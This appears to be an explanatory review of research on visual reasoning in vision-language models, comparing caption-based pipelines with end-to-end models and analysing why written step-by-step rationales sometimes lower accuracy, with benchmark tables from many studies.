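Always choosing the most frequent option would score 25.8%. Yue, Ni and colleagues conclude that the captions made no notable difference and that the questions need a deeper joint interpretation of image and text. But the two smaller models gained little even from the image. It added 2.8 points for FLAN-T5-XXL, and captions recovered about a quarter of that gain. It added 2.6 points for Vicuna-13B, and captions recovered about two thirds. Only GPT-4V gained much from the images, and GPT-4 was not tested with the captions. The result is therefore better evidence about the open models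 of 2023 than about captions.

*What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (Song, Khanuja and Neubig, 2024) tested VisProg on a task where the best end-to-end models did well. It used NLVR2, the set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, and MaRVL, which has the same task in Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin and uses photographs that native speakers chose to reflect their own cultures. Guessing would score about 50%.

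| System | NLVR2 | MaRVL, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| mBLIP | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| VisProg, programs by GPT-3 | 67.0% | 63.2% |
| Cambrian-8B | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| VisProg, programs by LLaMA2-70B | 67.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 60.3% | 53.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 54.9% | 52.9% |

VisProg scored well below the best end-to-end models and above several open ones. Song and colleagues helped VisProg by translating the MaRVL statements into English, while the end-to-end models in the table received the originals. Translation lowered GPT-4V's score to 76.1%, partly through errors such as turning a Mandarin word for a slightly bluish green into "turquoise". GPT-4V still scored far above VisProg, whose answers depend on ViLT, a much smaller and older vision model.

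A simpler pipeline did better than VisProg. For each statement, a language model wrote an instruction telling a vision-language model what to describe, such as the number and colours of the pencils. The vision-language model captioned each photograph separately, and LLaMA2-70B judged the statement from the two captions. On the English statements, which needed no translation, the pipeline raised accuracy from 54.9% to 77.8% with LLaVA-1.6-34B and from 60.3% to 70.3% with Qwen-VL.

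Part of that gain comes from adding a larger language model. Another part probably comes from showing the vision-language models one photograph at a time, since most such models had trained mainly on single images. GPT-4V was a strong model that could already handle two images, and having it write captions for GPT-4 to reason from raised the NLVR2 score only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for both approaches. The model captioned images in separate conversations, then answered questions from its own captions without the images. The tasks showed everyday objects in one of four positions, sometimes spread over several images, and asked the model to report or compare an object's category or location. The model had been especially poor at remembering locations, scoring 42% against 96% for people. Weng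 and colleagues report that models that struggled to reason directly from images improved markedly when they reasoned from their own captions.

The captions can't have contained anything that the model hadn't extracted from the images. When the model answered directly, it must therefore have had the necessary information and failed to use it, so these were process failures. But the captioning prompt did help by asking for each object's category and location, which are the properties that the tasks test. A general request for a description might not have worked as well, and a task that depends on a property the caption omits would again be limited by missing information.

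### Stronger text reasoners

By 2025, text-only models such as DeepSeek-R1 could solve much harder problems than the language models inside many end-to-end systems, so pairing one with a small vision model became an attractive way to build a system for mathematics and science.

Bi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning*, gave the text reasoner QwQ four tools: text recognition, captioning, answering questions about the image, and Python. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model, the system scored 68.9% on MMMU and 74.2% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone scored 58.6% and 68.2%. Removing text recognition lowered the system's score by about 7 points on each benchmark, and removing captions lowered it by about 3. Because the system adds a reasoner as well as tools, the comparison doesn't establish that separating vision from reasoning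 caused the improvement.

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. It tested GPT-4o with the images, and also without them but in conversation with a small vision-language model that described the images and answered GPT-4o's questions. All the systems used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-7B describing | GPT-4o with the image | DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B describing |
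|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.9% | 64.6% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 29.4% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| MathVista | 30.9% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| MathVision: competition problems | 28.8% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 48.5% |

GPT-4o scored higher with the image than with descriptions of it on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was MathVista, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone scored 65.1%, almost as high as GPT-4o, so both models in the pipeline were capable solvers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner, the pipeline outscored GPT-4o on every benchmark except MMMU. On these tests, changing the reasoner affected scores more than the loss of information in the descriptions did.

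The earlier MMMU result about captions doesn't extend to these systems. On MMMU, the descriptions recovered about four fifths of what the image added to GPT-4o's score. A single exchange scored 64.0%, so most of that gain didn't require a long conversation. But the small model had extra training for this role on conversations that GPT-4o wrote. It also gave the final answer after the discussion, with the image still available, so the system as a whole wasn't strictly limited to the information in the descriptions.

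*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a pipeline with end-to-end models based on the same language model. In the pipeline, called RAPID, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a caption and a tentative solution, and Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, uses both to produce an answer. RAPID averaged 47.5% over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic, compared with 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. Further training the vision model with rewards for correct tentative solutions added 3.0 points, and rewards for captions that led a text reasoner to the right answer added another 2.7. The resulting average of 53.2% was slightly higher than the 52.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has almost five times as many parameters as the whole pipeline.

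Two end-to-end models based on Qwen3-8B did better still. Keye-VL-8B averaged 58.6% and InternVL3.5-8B 60.3%, compared with 55.9% for a pipeline with a larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The pipeline's advantage disappeared once developers had built a strong language model into an end-to-end system, much as ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 had. The end-to-end models also had far more training, so their lead may not come entirely from direct access to the image. Gou and colleagues estimate that training RAPID's 7B version took about a thousandth of the computation and cost around $250. Users can also switch to a better text reasoner without retraining RAPID.

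Gou and colleagues also found that captions written for a specific question gave better results than general ones only after the extra training, by 53.2% to 51.1%. Before it, general captions did better, perhaps because Qwen2.5-VL had been trained more on them. Rewarding one version of the vision model for captions about four times as long barely changed the pipeline's accuracy.

In a last experiment, Gou and colleagues used the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for both stages and let it keep the image while it reasoned from its own description. Writing the description first raised the average across benchmarks from 44.7% to 46.1% but lowered accuracy on MathVista from 75.0% to 73.7%.

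## Experiments on why written steps can lose what the model saw

When step-by-step prompting makes an end-to-end model less accurate, no caption is to blame, since the model keeps its visual tokens throughout. It may even answer the same question correctly when asked directly. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
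|---|---|
| Length or format: any text between question and answer disturbs the answer | Irrelevant text of the same length does as much harm as a rationale |
| Fading attention: the model draws less on the image as the text grows | Showing the image again, or increasing attention to it, restores accuracy |
| Early commitment: the model settles on an answer and writes steps around it | The steps hardly change the answer |
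| A false written statement: the model writes something untrue about the image and answers from it | Correcting the statement corrects the answer, while changing the image does little |

More than one could be true, and the balance may differ between a rationale of a hundred words and one of several thousand.

### Filler text and a second look at the image

Zhang, whose examples of false spatial relations matched the case of the two mugs, directly tested all the explanations except early commitment. The study covers 15 open models and six closed ones, using questions with two options, such as whether one shape is in front of another. For direct answering, the experiment starts the model's reply with "Answer: (" and takes the option letter the model considers more probable. For step-by-step prompting, the model first writes up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step." In the open models,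 this setup prevents reasoning before a direct answer and ensures that every answer is readable.

To test the effect of length, Zhang replaced the rationale with sentences about the history of paper-making, cut to the same number of tokens. To test whether the models had lost access to the image, Zhang showed it again after the rationale. The main set had 2,850 questions about position and depth, some on photographs and some on generated scenes. Accuracy, in percent, was:

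| Model | Direct | Filler text | Step by step | Step by step, then the image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 74.1 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 | 74.4 | 72.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.4 | not tested |
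| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Filler text left accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. In the table, the answer comes in a new reply after the filler. When both were in the same reply, however, the filler lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points by shifting the model's preference for one option letter over the other. The rationales lowered accuracy in either format, since moving the answer to a new reply changed step-by-step accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

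Showing the image again next to the answer recovered at most 0.8 points, less than it should have if the models had merely lost track of the image.

Much of the loss in the table comes from 500 generated scenes in which the front shape is always the larger one. A model can do well on these scenes by choosing the larger shape, and some models apparently did so until they were prompted to write out their reasoning. Without these scenes, three of the eight models still lose a statistically significant amount, and one gains.

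### The same rationale with a different image

Zhang's central experiment uses 200 pairs of generated scenes. Both scenes in a pair show the same two overlapping shapes, but with a different one in front. The front shape is never the larger one, so size is not a clue to which one is in front. Qwen3-VL-8B answered one pair correctly when asked directly. With step-by-step prompting, it wrote that a hexagon was on top in both scenes and answered yes both times.

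A model might write a different rationale for each twin, so comparing ordinary step-by-step answers wouldn't show whether the final answer still depends on the image. Zhang therefore kept the rationale for one scene, removed its concluding sentence, and measured the answer with each image in turn. Let I be the original image, I′ its twin, r the fixed rationale and a\* the correct answer for I. The effect of the image is:

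effect = P(a\* | I, r) − P(a\* | I′, r)

A value of 100 points means that the answer follows the image, and 0 means that the image makes no difference. For direct answering, r is empty. A second version of the test used 151 photographs with questions about left and right, where mirroring the photograph reverses the correct answer. The effects, in points, were:

| Model | Twins, direct | Twins, own rationale fixed | Mirrored photographs, direct | Mirrored photographs, own rationale fixed |
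|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 | 82.8 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 | 55.6 | 1.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 10.6 |

On the twins, only Molmo-7B-D and Qwen3-VL-8B used the depth order much when answering directly, so the other models' use of it could not fall much. The photographs are better evidence because every model used them in its direct answers. On average, mirroring changed the direct answers by 69.6 points and the answers with a fixed rationale by 3.4. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, dropped the most on the twins, from 92.8 points to 0.1.

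Some of this influence came from hints of a conclusion left in the rationale. When Zhang removed these hints more strictly, the image's effect for Qwen3-VL-32B rose to 24.2 points, still far below its effect on direct answers.

Zhang accepts that a coherent reasoner should follow its own rationale. In ordinary use, nobody swaps the image after the model has described it correctly, and following the rationale does harm when the rationale was wrong from the start. In the photograph test, the seven models' rationales ended in a false relation 125 times, and the models never overrode it based on the original photograph.

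### How the text goes wrong

To find where a rationale goes wrong, Zhang cut it off after every sentence and measured the probability of the correct option. On questions that the models answered correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them, this probability stayed at about 0.73 until two or three sentences before it fell below one half for good. Depending on the model, 69 to 89% of these falls came at a sentence stating a spatial relation. In one set of generated scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra judged that 88.0% of these sentences contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of such sentences in comparable rationales that led to correct answers.

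Across the seven models and three sets of overlapping shapes, writing out steps turned 3,014 right answers into wrong ones. In 57% of these cases, the last relation the model stated before concluding was false. In another 24%, that relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, and in 20% the model stated no relation (percentages are rounded). Writing out steps also corrected 2,502 wrong answers, so accuracy fell by only about 2.6 points overall.

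Wrong conclusions were most common when the question reversed the wording of the rationale. After writing a true relation, the models answered wrongly on 29.5% of reversed questions and 2.4% of questions that repeated its wording. Molmo-7B-D had particular trouble with reversed questions. When Zhang inserted a true statement that one shape was in front of another, the model correctly answered 99.0% of questions that used the same wording, but only 17.1% of questions that asked whether the second shape was behind the first. False relations caused 23% of Molmo-7B-D's losses and wrong conclusions caused 61%, while for Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 96% and 2%.

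The models' internal activations often contained the correct depth order even when the models wrote the opposite. A simple classifier trained on those activations recovered the true order with 88 to 93% balanced accuracy in the three core models tested. But adjusting the activations in the direction the classifier found brought no overall gain, so the information may not have been in a form the models could use for writing.

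Editing the text provides stronger evidence that its content matters. Zhang replaced the first relation in each rationale with the true one and let the model continue. In five of six models, accuracy rose to between 14.3 and 34.9 points above direct answering. Molmo-7B-D, which tends to draw wrong conclusions, scored 12.3 points below. Replacing the relation with a neutral sentence didn't restore accuracy, because the models made new errors later in the text. Inserting the true relation requires knowing it beforehand, so this edit can test the explanation but not improve a working system.

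Zhang compares the failure with verbal overshadowing, which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler described in 1990. People who have described a face in words can become worse at recognizing it later. Zhang also cites 2025 work by Ryan Liu and colleagues, which found that chain-of-thought prompting can hurt models on tasks where deliberate thinking hurts people. These similar results don't show that the cause is the same. A person recognizing a face later has to rely on memory, while the model still has the image as input.

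### When a written relation is better than a direct answer

Writing out a relation can also give a better answer than answering directly. When answering directly, four of the seven models chose the lower shape as the closer one on 85 to 96% of questions in a set where this rule was right only half the time. Zhang found that writing steps weakened the models' reliance on this rule in all 13 open models tested on that set. In the invented mug example, the same rule appeared in the rationale and led to the wrong answer, but only 6% of the losses ended in a false relation based on vertical position, compared with 38% that misread the overlap.

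Whether steps help therefore depends largely on whether a model writes relations more accurately than it answers directly. Let W be the accuracy of the written relations and e the share of conclusions that reverse them. If the question has two options and every answer follows from a written relation, step-by-step accuracy is:

accuracy = W(1 − e) + (1 − W)e

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the written relations are true and the model reverses 5% of its conclusions, whether the relation is true or false. It reaches the right answer from a true relation in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, and by reversing a false one in another 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, so its accuracy is 77%. Steps of this quality would raise accuracy by 17 points if the model scores 60% when answering directly, but lower it by 8 points if it scores 85%.

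In real results, written steps sometimes lower accuracy and sometimes raise it. On the set that balances height and size, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96.3% when answering directly and lost 6.0 points with steps, because the relations it wrote down were less accurate than its direct answers. InternVL3.5-38B scored 64.2% directly and gained 11.6 points with steps. Two reasoning-trained models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points. Their answers followed their written text as closely as other models' answers did, but that text was more accurate than their direct answers.

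On questions about depth in photographs, the gap between relation accuracy and direct accuracy predicted the effect of written steps to within 1.3 points on average. Such a close match is to be expected if answers almost always follow the written relation, because the two must then have similar accuracy. The gap can also be calculated only after the relations have been written and checked, so a user can't use it to choose a prompt in advance.

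Written steps can raise accuracy on some kinds of question and lower it on others, which helps to explain why many benchmark averages barely move. On a separate pool of 767 questions about photographs, the steps changed overall accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.3 points across the seven models, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Within that pool, the steps lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on one test of relative depth and raised it by 8.6 points on questions about which object is higher.

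### Six closed models

Five of the six closed models scored at least 99% on the original twins, so Zhang made harder ones with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and distracting shapes. Step-by-step prompting didn't significantly reduce any closed model's ability to judge depth on the harder twins. But the direct condition often included hidden reasoning, so this comparison mostly measures the effect of adding visible steps to hidden ones.

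For the swap test, each model received its own earlier rationale, without the conclusion, as a previous reply. A new message then asked only for the option letter, with either the original image or its twin. All six ran at the lowest reasoning setting that Zhang could use. For comparison, the models also wrote new rationales for each image. On 150 of the hard questions, the image effects were:

| Model | New rationale for each image | Own rationale fixed | Hidden reasoning when answering from the fixed rationale |
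|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | On every call with the swapped image |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | On 145 of 150 calls with the swapped image |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 | Not reported by the service |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 | Off |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 | Off |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 | Off, though some calls still returned reasoning |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new image even when it contradicted what they had written. The other three followed their text, much as the open models had. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the effect on the hard questions was already too small to fall much, but the model showed the same pattern on an easier set, where the effect fell from 81.3 points to 12.8.

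The first group may have learned in training to check the image, or reasoning before answering may have made the difference, or both. All three models that followed their text ran with reasoning off, while at least two in the first group reasoned before answering. The few calls without hidden reasoning don't settle the question. On the easier set, GPT-6-Astra followed the image in all 59 pairs that it answered without reasoning. On the hard set, it gave the same answer to both images in all five such pairs. The model determined when to reason, so these pairs aren't a random sample. A clean test would run one model on the same questions with reasoning on and off.

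On 17 of the hard questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had written a relation that was false for the original image. Zhang's analysis indicates that the model detected changes to the image but didn't correct relations that had been false from the start.

Fine-tuning can teach an open model to use the image at this point. In a pilot, Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on its own rationales for generated scenes, with answers that always matched the image. With the original rationale held fixed, the effect of mirroring a photograph rose from 1.3 points to 90.7, and the model's 3.0-point loss from step-by-step prompting on the main set almost disappeared. The pilot covered only one model, which had already learned one of the question formats. Without training, no method Zhang tried beat direct answering on average, including one that replaced free text with a structured list of objects and positions.

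### Early commitment

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Sanchit Sinha and colleagues, attributes the losses to two other causes, that models settle on an answer too early and that they make too little use of the visual tokens while writing their steps. Besides the losses on charts, it reports that writing steps lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 3.8 points on CV-Bench, a general vision test, and by 0.5 points on CLEVR's geometric scenes.

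Sinha and colleagues measure how early a model commits to an answer. They cut off its rationale after each token, add "Therefore the answer is", and record the probability of the correct answer. They combine these probabilities into a score that is high when the correct answer is already likely near the start. Smaller models usually scored higher, which the researchers take as a sign that these models choose an answer first and then write a rationale to fit it.

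But the score tracks only the correct answer. A model that was sure of that answer from the start and kept to it would do exactly as well with steps as without them. Early commitment is therefore a better explanation of why steps might not help than of why they hurt. Steps can hurt only if the model abandons a correct direct answer, as it does in Zhang's sentence-by-sentence measurements.

The commitment scores don't closely track the accuracy losses either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 0.77 on both charts and CLEVR, but writing steps lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points on charts and 0.5 on CLEVR. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma-12B had almost identical step-by-step accuracy on charts, though their commitment scores were 0.94 and 0.41.

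The attention measure divides the total attention that visual tokens receive during the answer by the total they receive during the rationale. A high ratio is meant to show that the model delays attending to the image until it answers. Because these are totals, a longer rationale lowers the ratio even if each of its tokens attends to the image just as much. The ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 0.79 on charts and 0.30 on CV-Bench, where writing steps lowered accuracy almost as much as on charts.

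Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned six open models with a training loss that addresses both problems:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + penalty for early commitment + penalty for low image attention

The first penalty applies when the answer's first token is already likely during the first half of the rationale. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on worked steps, the new loss improved step-by-step accuracy by 1.6 to 9.0 points on CLEVR and changed it by −0.2 to +2.2 points on charts. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, accuracy was 84.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 84.7% with only the commitment penalty added, 85.6% with only the attention penalty added, and 86.5% with both.

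The attention penalty therefore contributed more in the one case where Sinha and colleagues separated them. The trained models also relied more on the relevant part of the image. Covering that part lowered confidence in the original answer by about 60 points on CLEVR, compared with 28 after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports training models to use the image as they write, which may help by making their statements more accurate. It doesn't show that low attention caused the original losses, and written steps still did worse than direct answering on charts in all six models after the training.

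The two studies disagree more about what a loss consists of than about what good training would do. A model that pays too little attention to the image might well write a false relation, and Zhang's account covers only what happens after that relation is written. Zhang's questions about two shapes also suit that account unusually well, because a single relation decides the answer. A chart question may need several values and a calculation, and nobody has broken down losses sentence by sentence in the same way for the charts that Sinha and colleagues used.

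### Fading attention in long rationales

The idea that models lose track of the image comes mainly from studies of longer rationales. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) calls this visual forgetting and reports that attention to the image gradually declines as the model reasons. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that this attention eventually fell to negligible levels. Jin and colleagues found that models also re-examine the image less as a long rationale continues. *Remember-R1* (2026) introduces training rewards meant to slow the decline in attention.

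Some decline in attention to the image is unavoidable, and it would be harmless if the model had only stopped attending to irrelevant background. However, *Don't Blink* (2026) found that attention to the region containing the evidence also fell, by 53.3 to 90.8% in nine combinations of model and benchmark. Even this drop doesn't prove harm, because a model that has correctly copied a number from a chart has less reason to attend to the chart again.

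Interventions are more informative than attention measurements. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, showing the model the image again at regular intervals raised accuracy about 1.5% above ordinary reasoning. This gain is larger than Zhang found with short rationales, but smaller than one would expect if forgetting the image were the main cause of errors.

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, planted a false sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open reasoning-trained models. In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identified a cap as black, but answered red after a sentence calling it red was planted. On questions about photographs that each model could otherwise answer, the models recovered from the false sentence 50% of the time on average. When the planted sentence made no factual claim, accuracy was 94%. When a text description replaced the photograph, recovery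 from the false sentence rose to 86%, so the models were much better at checking a statement against text than against an image.

Recovery from the image ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. It averaged 69% on charts and 78% on pictures of mathematics problems, where a false value is more likely to clash with something else on the page, while a wrong colour usually looks as plausible as the right one.

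The models that adopted the false sentence still attended to the image. In nine of 12 combinations of model and task, Lyu and colleagues found no clear difference in image attention between rationales where the model adopted the sentence and those where it recovered. Increasing that attention changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. However, they measured attention only over the 100 tokens after the planted sentence, which is little evidence of what happens thousands of tokens later.

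Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, got a different result when they increased attention to the image. They let 15 open models write a rationale, swapped the image for a similar one with a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the models continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on the new images alone but 34.1% after the swap. Doubling attention to the image raised accuracy by 7.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and by 18.2 points for the Thinking version, but even the larger gain recovered less than half of the accuracy lost after the swap.

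The two studies used different models and different kinds of false text. Lyu and colleagues put one false sentence before a rationale the model otherwise wrote freely, whereas Shi and colleagues kept an entire rationale about another image. Low attention may be an obstacle after a long rationale but not immediately after a single false sentence, which would explain why increasing it helped in Shi and colleagues' experiment but hardly at all in Lyu and colleagues'.

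Shi and colleagues also found that reasoning-trained ("thinking") versions mostly lost more from the swap than ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points in its Thinking version and 17.9 in its Instruct version. When they kept only part of the rationale, accuracy fell steadily as that part got longer. The drop could come from the length itself or from the additional statements about the wrong image that a longer part contains. Testing filler text of the kind Zhang used would separate the two effects.

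Short and long rationales therefore seem to fail in the same way, with the model basing its answer on a false statement in the rationale. The planted sentences caused this failure in models built for long reasoning. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) likewise found that false statements in the rationale made false answers more likely, while rationales without them almost always led to sound answers. Fading attention probably worsens the problem in long rationales by making a correction less likely. No experiment has yet varied only the distance between a false statement and the answer, which would test this most directly.

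A long rationale doesn't make the image inaccessible to the model. When Shi and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking in a user message to check the image again, its accuracy after the swap rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, with the whole earlier rationale still in its input. A similar sentence in the model's own reasoning didn't produce this gain, and it increased attention to the image only about half as much. Zhang's open models gained almost nothing from a new message with the image, but that message called for a final answer and allowed only an option letter, while Shi and colleagues let the model write out its re-examination.

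## Training models to reason step by step about images

Zero-shot prompting changes the instruction but not the model. Developers can also train a model on written rationales, or reward it for reaching correct answers after writing out its steps. If accuracy rises after this training, that isn't evidence that a prompt alone would have produced the same improvement. The effects of prompting and training are now hard to separate, because developers tune many models on step-by-step solutions before anyone prompts them.

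### Explanations from school science

Training a model to write rationales requires example rationales. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science lessons. About half the questions have an image. Nine in ten have a written explanation of the answer, and most also have a "lecture", a passage of general background on the topic.

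In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the language models received each image as a caption. UnifiedQA, a small model fine-tuned on the questions, scored 70.1% when trained to give only the answer and 74.1% when trained to give the answer followed by the lecture and explanation. GPT-3 improved from 74.0% to 75.2% when the two worked examples in its prompt also included the lecture and explanation after the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer can't help the model produce it, so UnifiedQA must have benefited from the extra text during training, and GPT-3 from the longer examples, although Lu and colleagues present both gains as benefits of chain of thought.

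On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3 scored 73.6% when it gave the answer first, but between 51.5% and 60.6% when it gave the lecture, the explanation or both first. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to replies that ended early or reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Putting the correct explanation into GPT-3's input raised its score to 94.0%. With only the correct lecture, it scored 73.6%. The higher score is little evidence of better reasoning, since an explanation can contain the answer. For example, an explanation about two magnets ends by concluding that they will attract each other, which is one of the options.

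### Two stages and two magnets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a model of about 200 million parameters on ScienceQA in several ways. Their final system, Multimodal-CoT, splits the work between two copies of the model:

r = F₁(q, I)

a = F₂(q, r, I)

The researchers separately trained two copies of the same architecture, F₁ and F₂. F₁ learns to generate the human-written explanation r from the question q and the image I, and F₂ learns to choose the answer a from q, I and r. F₂ receives human-written explanations during training but F₁'s explanations during testing, so it has little opportunity to learn to handle false explanations.

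| Input | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answer alone | 81.63% |
| Text only | Rationale, then answer | 69.32% |
| Text only | Answer, then rationale | 69.68% |
| Text only | Rationale and answer in separate stages | 78.57% |
| Text and captions | Separate stages | 79.37% |
| Text and image features | Separate stages | 85.31% |
| Text and image features | Answer alone | 82.62% |

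Writing the rationale first lowered the text-only model's accuracy by 12.3 points. All the outputs fit within the length limit, so the cause that Lu and colleagues suggested for GPT-3 doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to false rationales. They examined 50 of the two-stage text-only model's errors and found invented visual details in 56%. For a question about two magnets, the model wrote that the south pole of one was closest to the south pole of the other, correctly stated that like poles repel, and gave the wrong answer. The question's text described the magnets only as "placed as shown", so a model without the picture had to guess which poles faced each other.

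False rationales can't explain the whole loss, because the model did almost as badly when it wrote the rationale after the answer, where it couldn't affect the answer. Training one model to produce a long text and an answer together seems to have hurt performance in itself, and separating the two recovered about nine of the 12 points.

Image features corrected 60.7% of the errors that involved invented details, including the one about the magnets. They improved the two-stage system by 6.7 points but direct answering by only one, so they helped mainly by making the rationales more accurate. Captions added only 0.8 points, perhaps because a general caption rarely includes details such as the positions of a magnet's poles.

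Rationales raised accuracy by 2.7 points over answering directly from the same image features. This comparison is the fairest measure of what they contributed, and the gain is much smaller than the 16 points between the best and worst rows. In a larger version of the model, with 738 million parameters, the gain was 5.9 points, from 84.56% to 90.45%.

Multimodal-CoT learned to write ScienceQA explanations from thousands of examples, which is quite different from responding to a general instruction to think. The skill didn't transfer well to MMMU's college-level questions, which the model had not trained on. The larger version scored 28.7%, only a few points better than always choosing the most frequent option.

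### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning removes the need for human-written rationales. The model writes its own, a program checks the final answer, and training makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey of multimodal reasoning methods by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists two methods from late 2024 that use reinforcement learning and six from the first three months of 2025, including the influential text model DeepSeek-R1.

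*HopChain* (2026) gives the basic form of the reward for a reply o to a question with correct answer a:

R(o, a) = 1 if the answer in o is equivalent to a, and 0 otherwise

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several replies to each question and compares their rewards. Each reply receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

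Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the replies are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. If G replies are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance of getting both right and wrong replies is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With five replies, this is about 94% when p is 0.5 but only 23% when p is 0.95.

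The reward applies to the whole reply. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that every step therefore gets the same credit, whether or not it is correct. If a model misdescribes the picture but still picks the right option, training reinforces the false description along with the answer.

### Training with and without written thinking

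Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, tested whether the written steps are needed at all. They trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL by reinforcement learning under two conditions. In one, the prompt asked for a thinking process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags, and the reward covered both the format and the answer. In the other, the prompt asked only for the answer, and the model earned a reward only if its entire output matched the correct answer, so any written reasoning scored zero. Accuracy after training, in percent, was:

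| Task | 2B, with thinking | 2B, without | 7B, with thinking | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench: counting, position and depth | 70.4 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Image classification, four datasets | 71.6 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| PuzzleVQA: puzzles with visual patterns | 52.5 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA: algorithmic puzzles | 27.7 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| MathVista | 44.9 | 48.8 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
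| MathVision | 16.5 | 13.5 | 21.7 | 18.1 |

Thinking helped the 7B model with mathematics but made no difference or hurt elsewhere. Within MathVista, it helped most on word problems, where the model scored 68.3% with thinking and 56.5% without. The 2B model did better without thinking on everything except MathVision, and much of the reasoning it learned to write was trivial. It is surprising that thinking didn't help the 7B model with puzzles, since they require inference. Li and colleagues suggest that the inference is visual and that putting it into words leads the model to make things up, but they also say a 7B model may just be poor at such puzzles.

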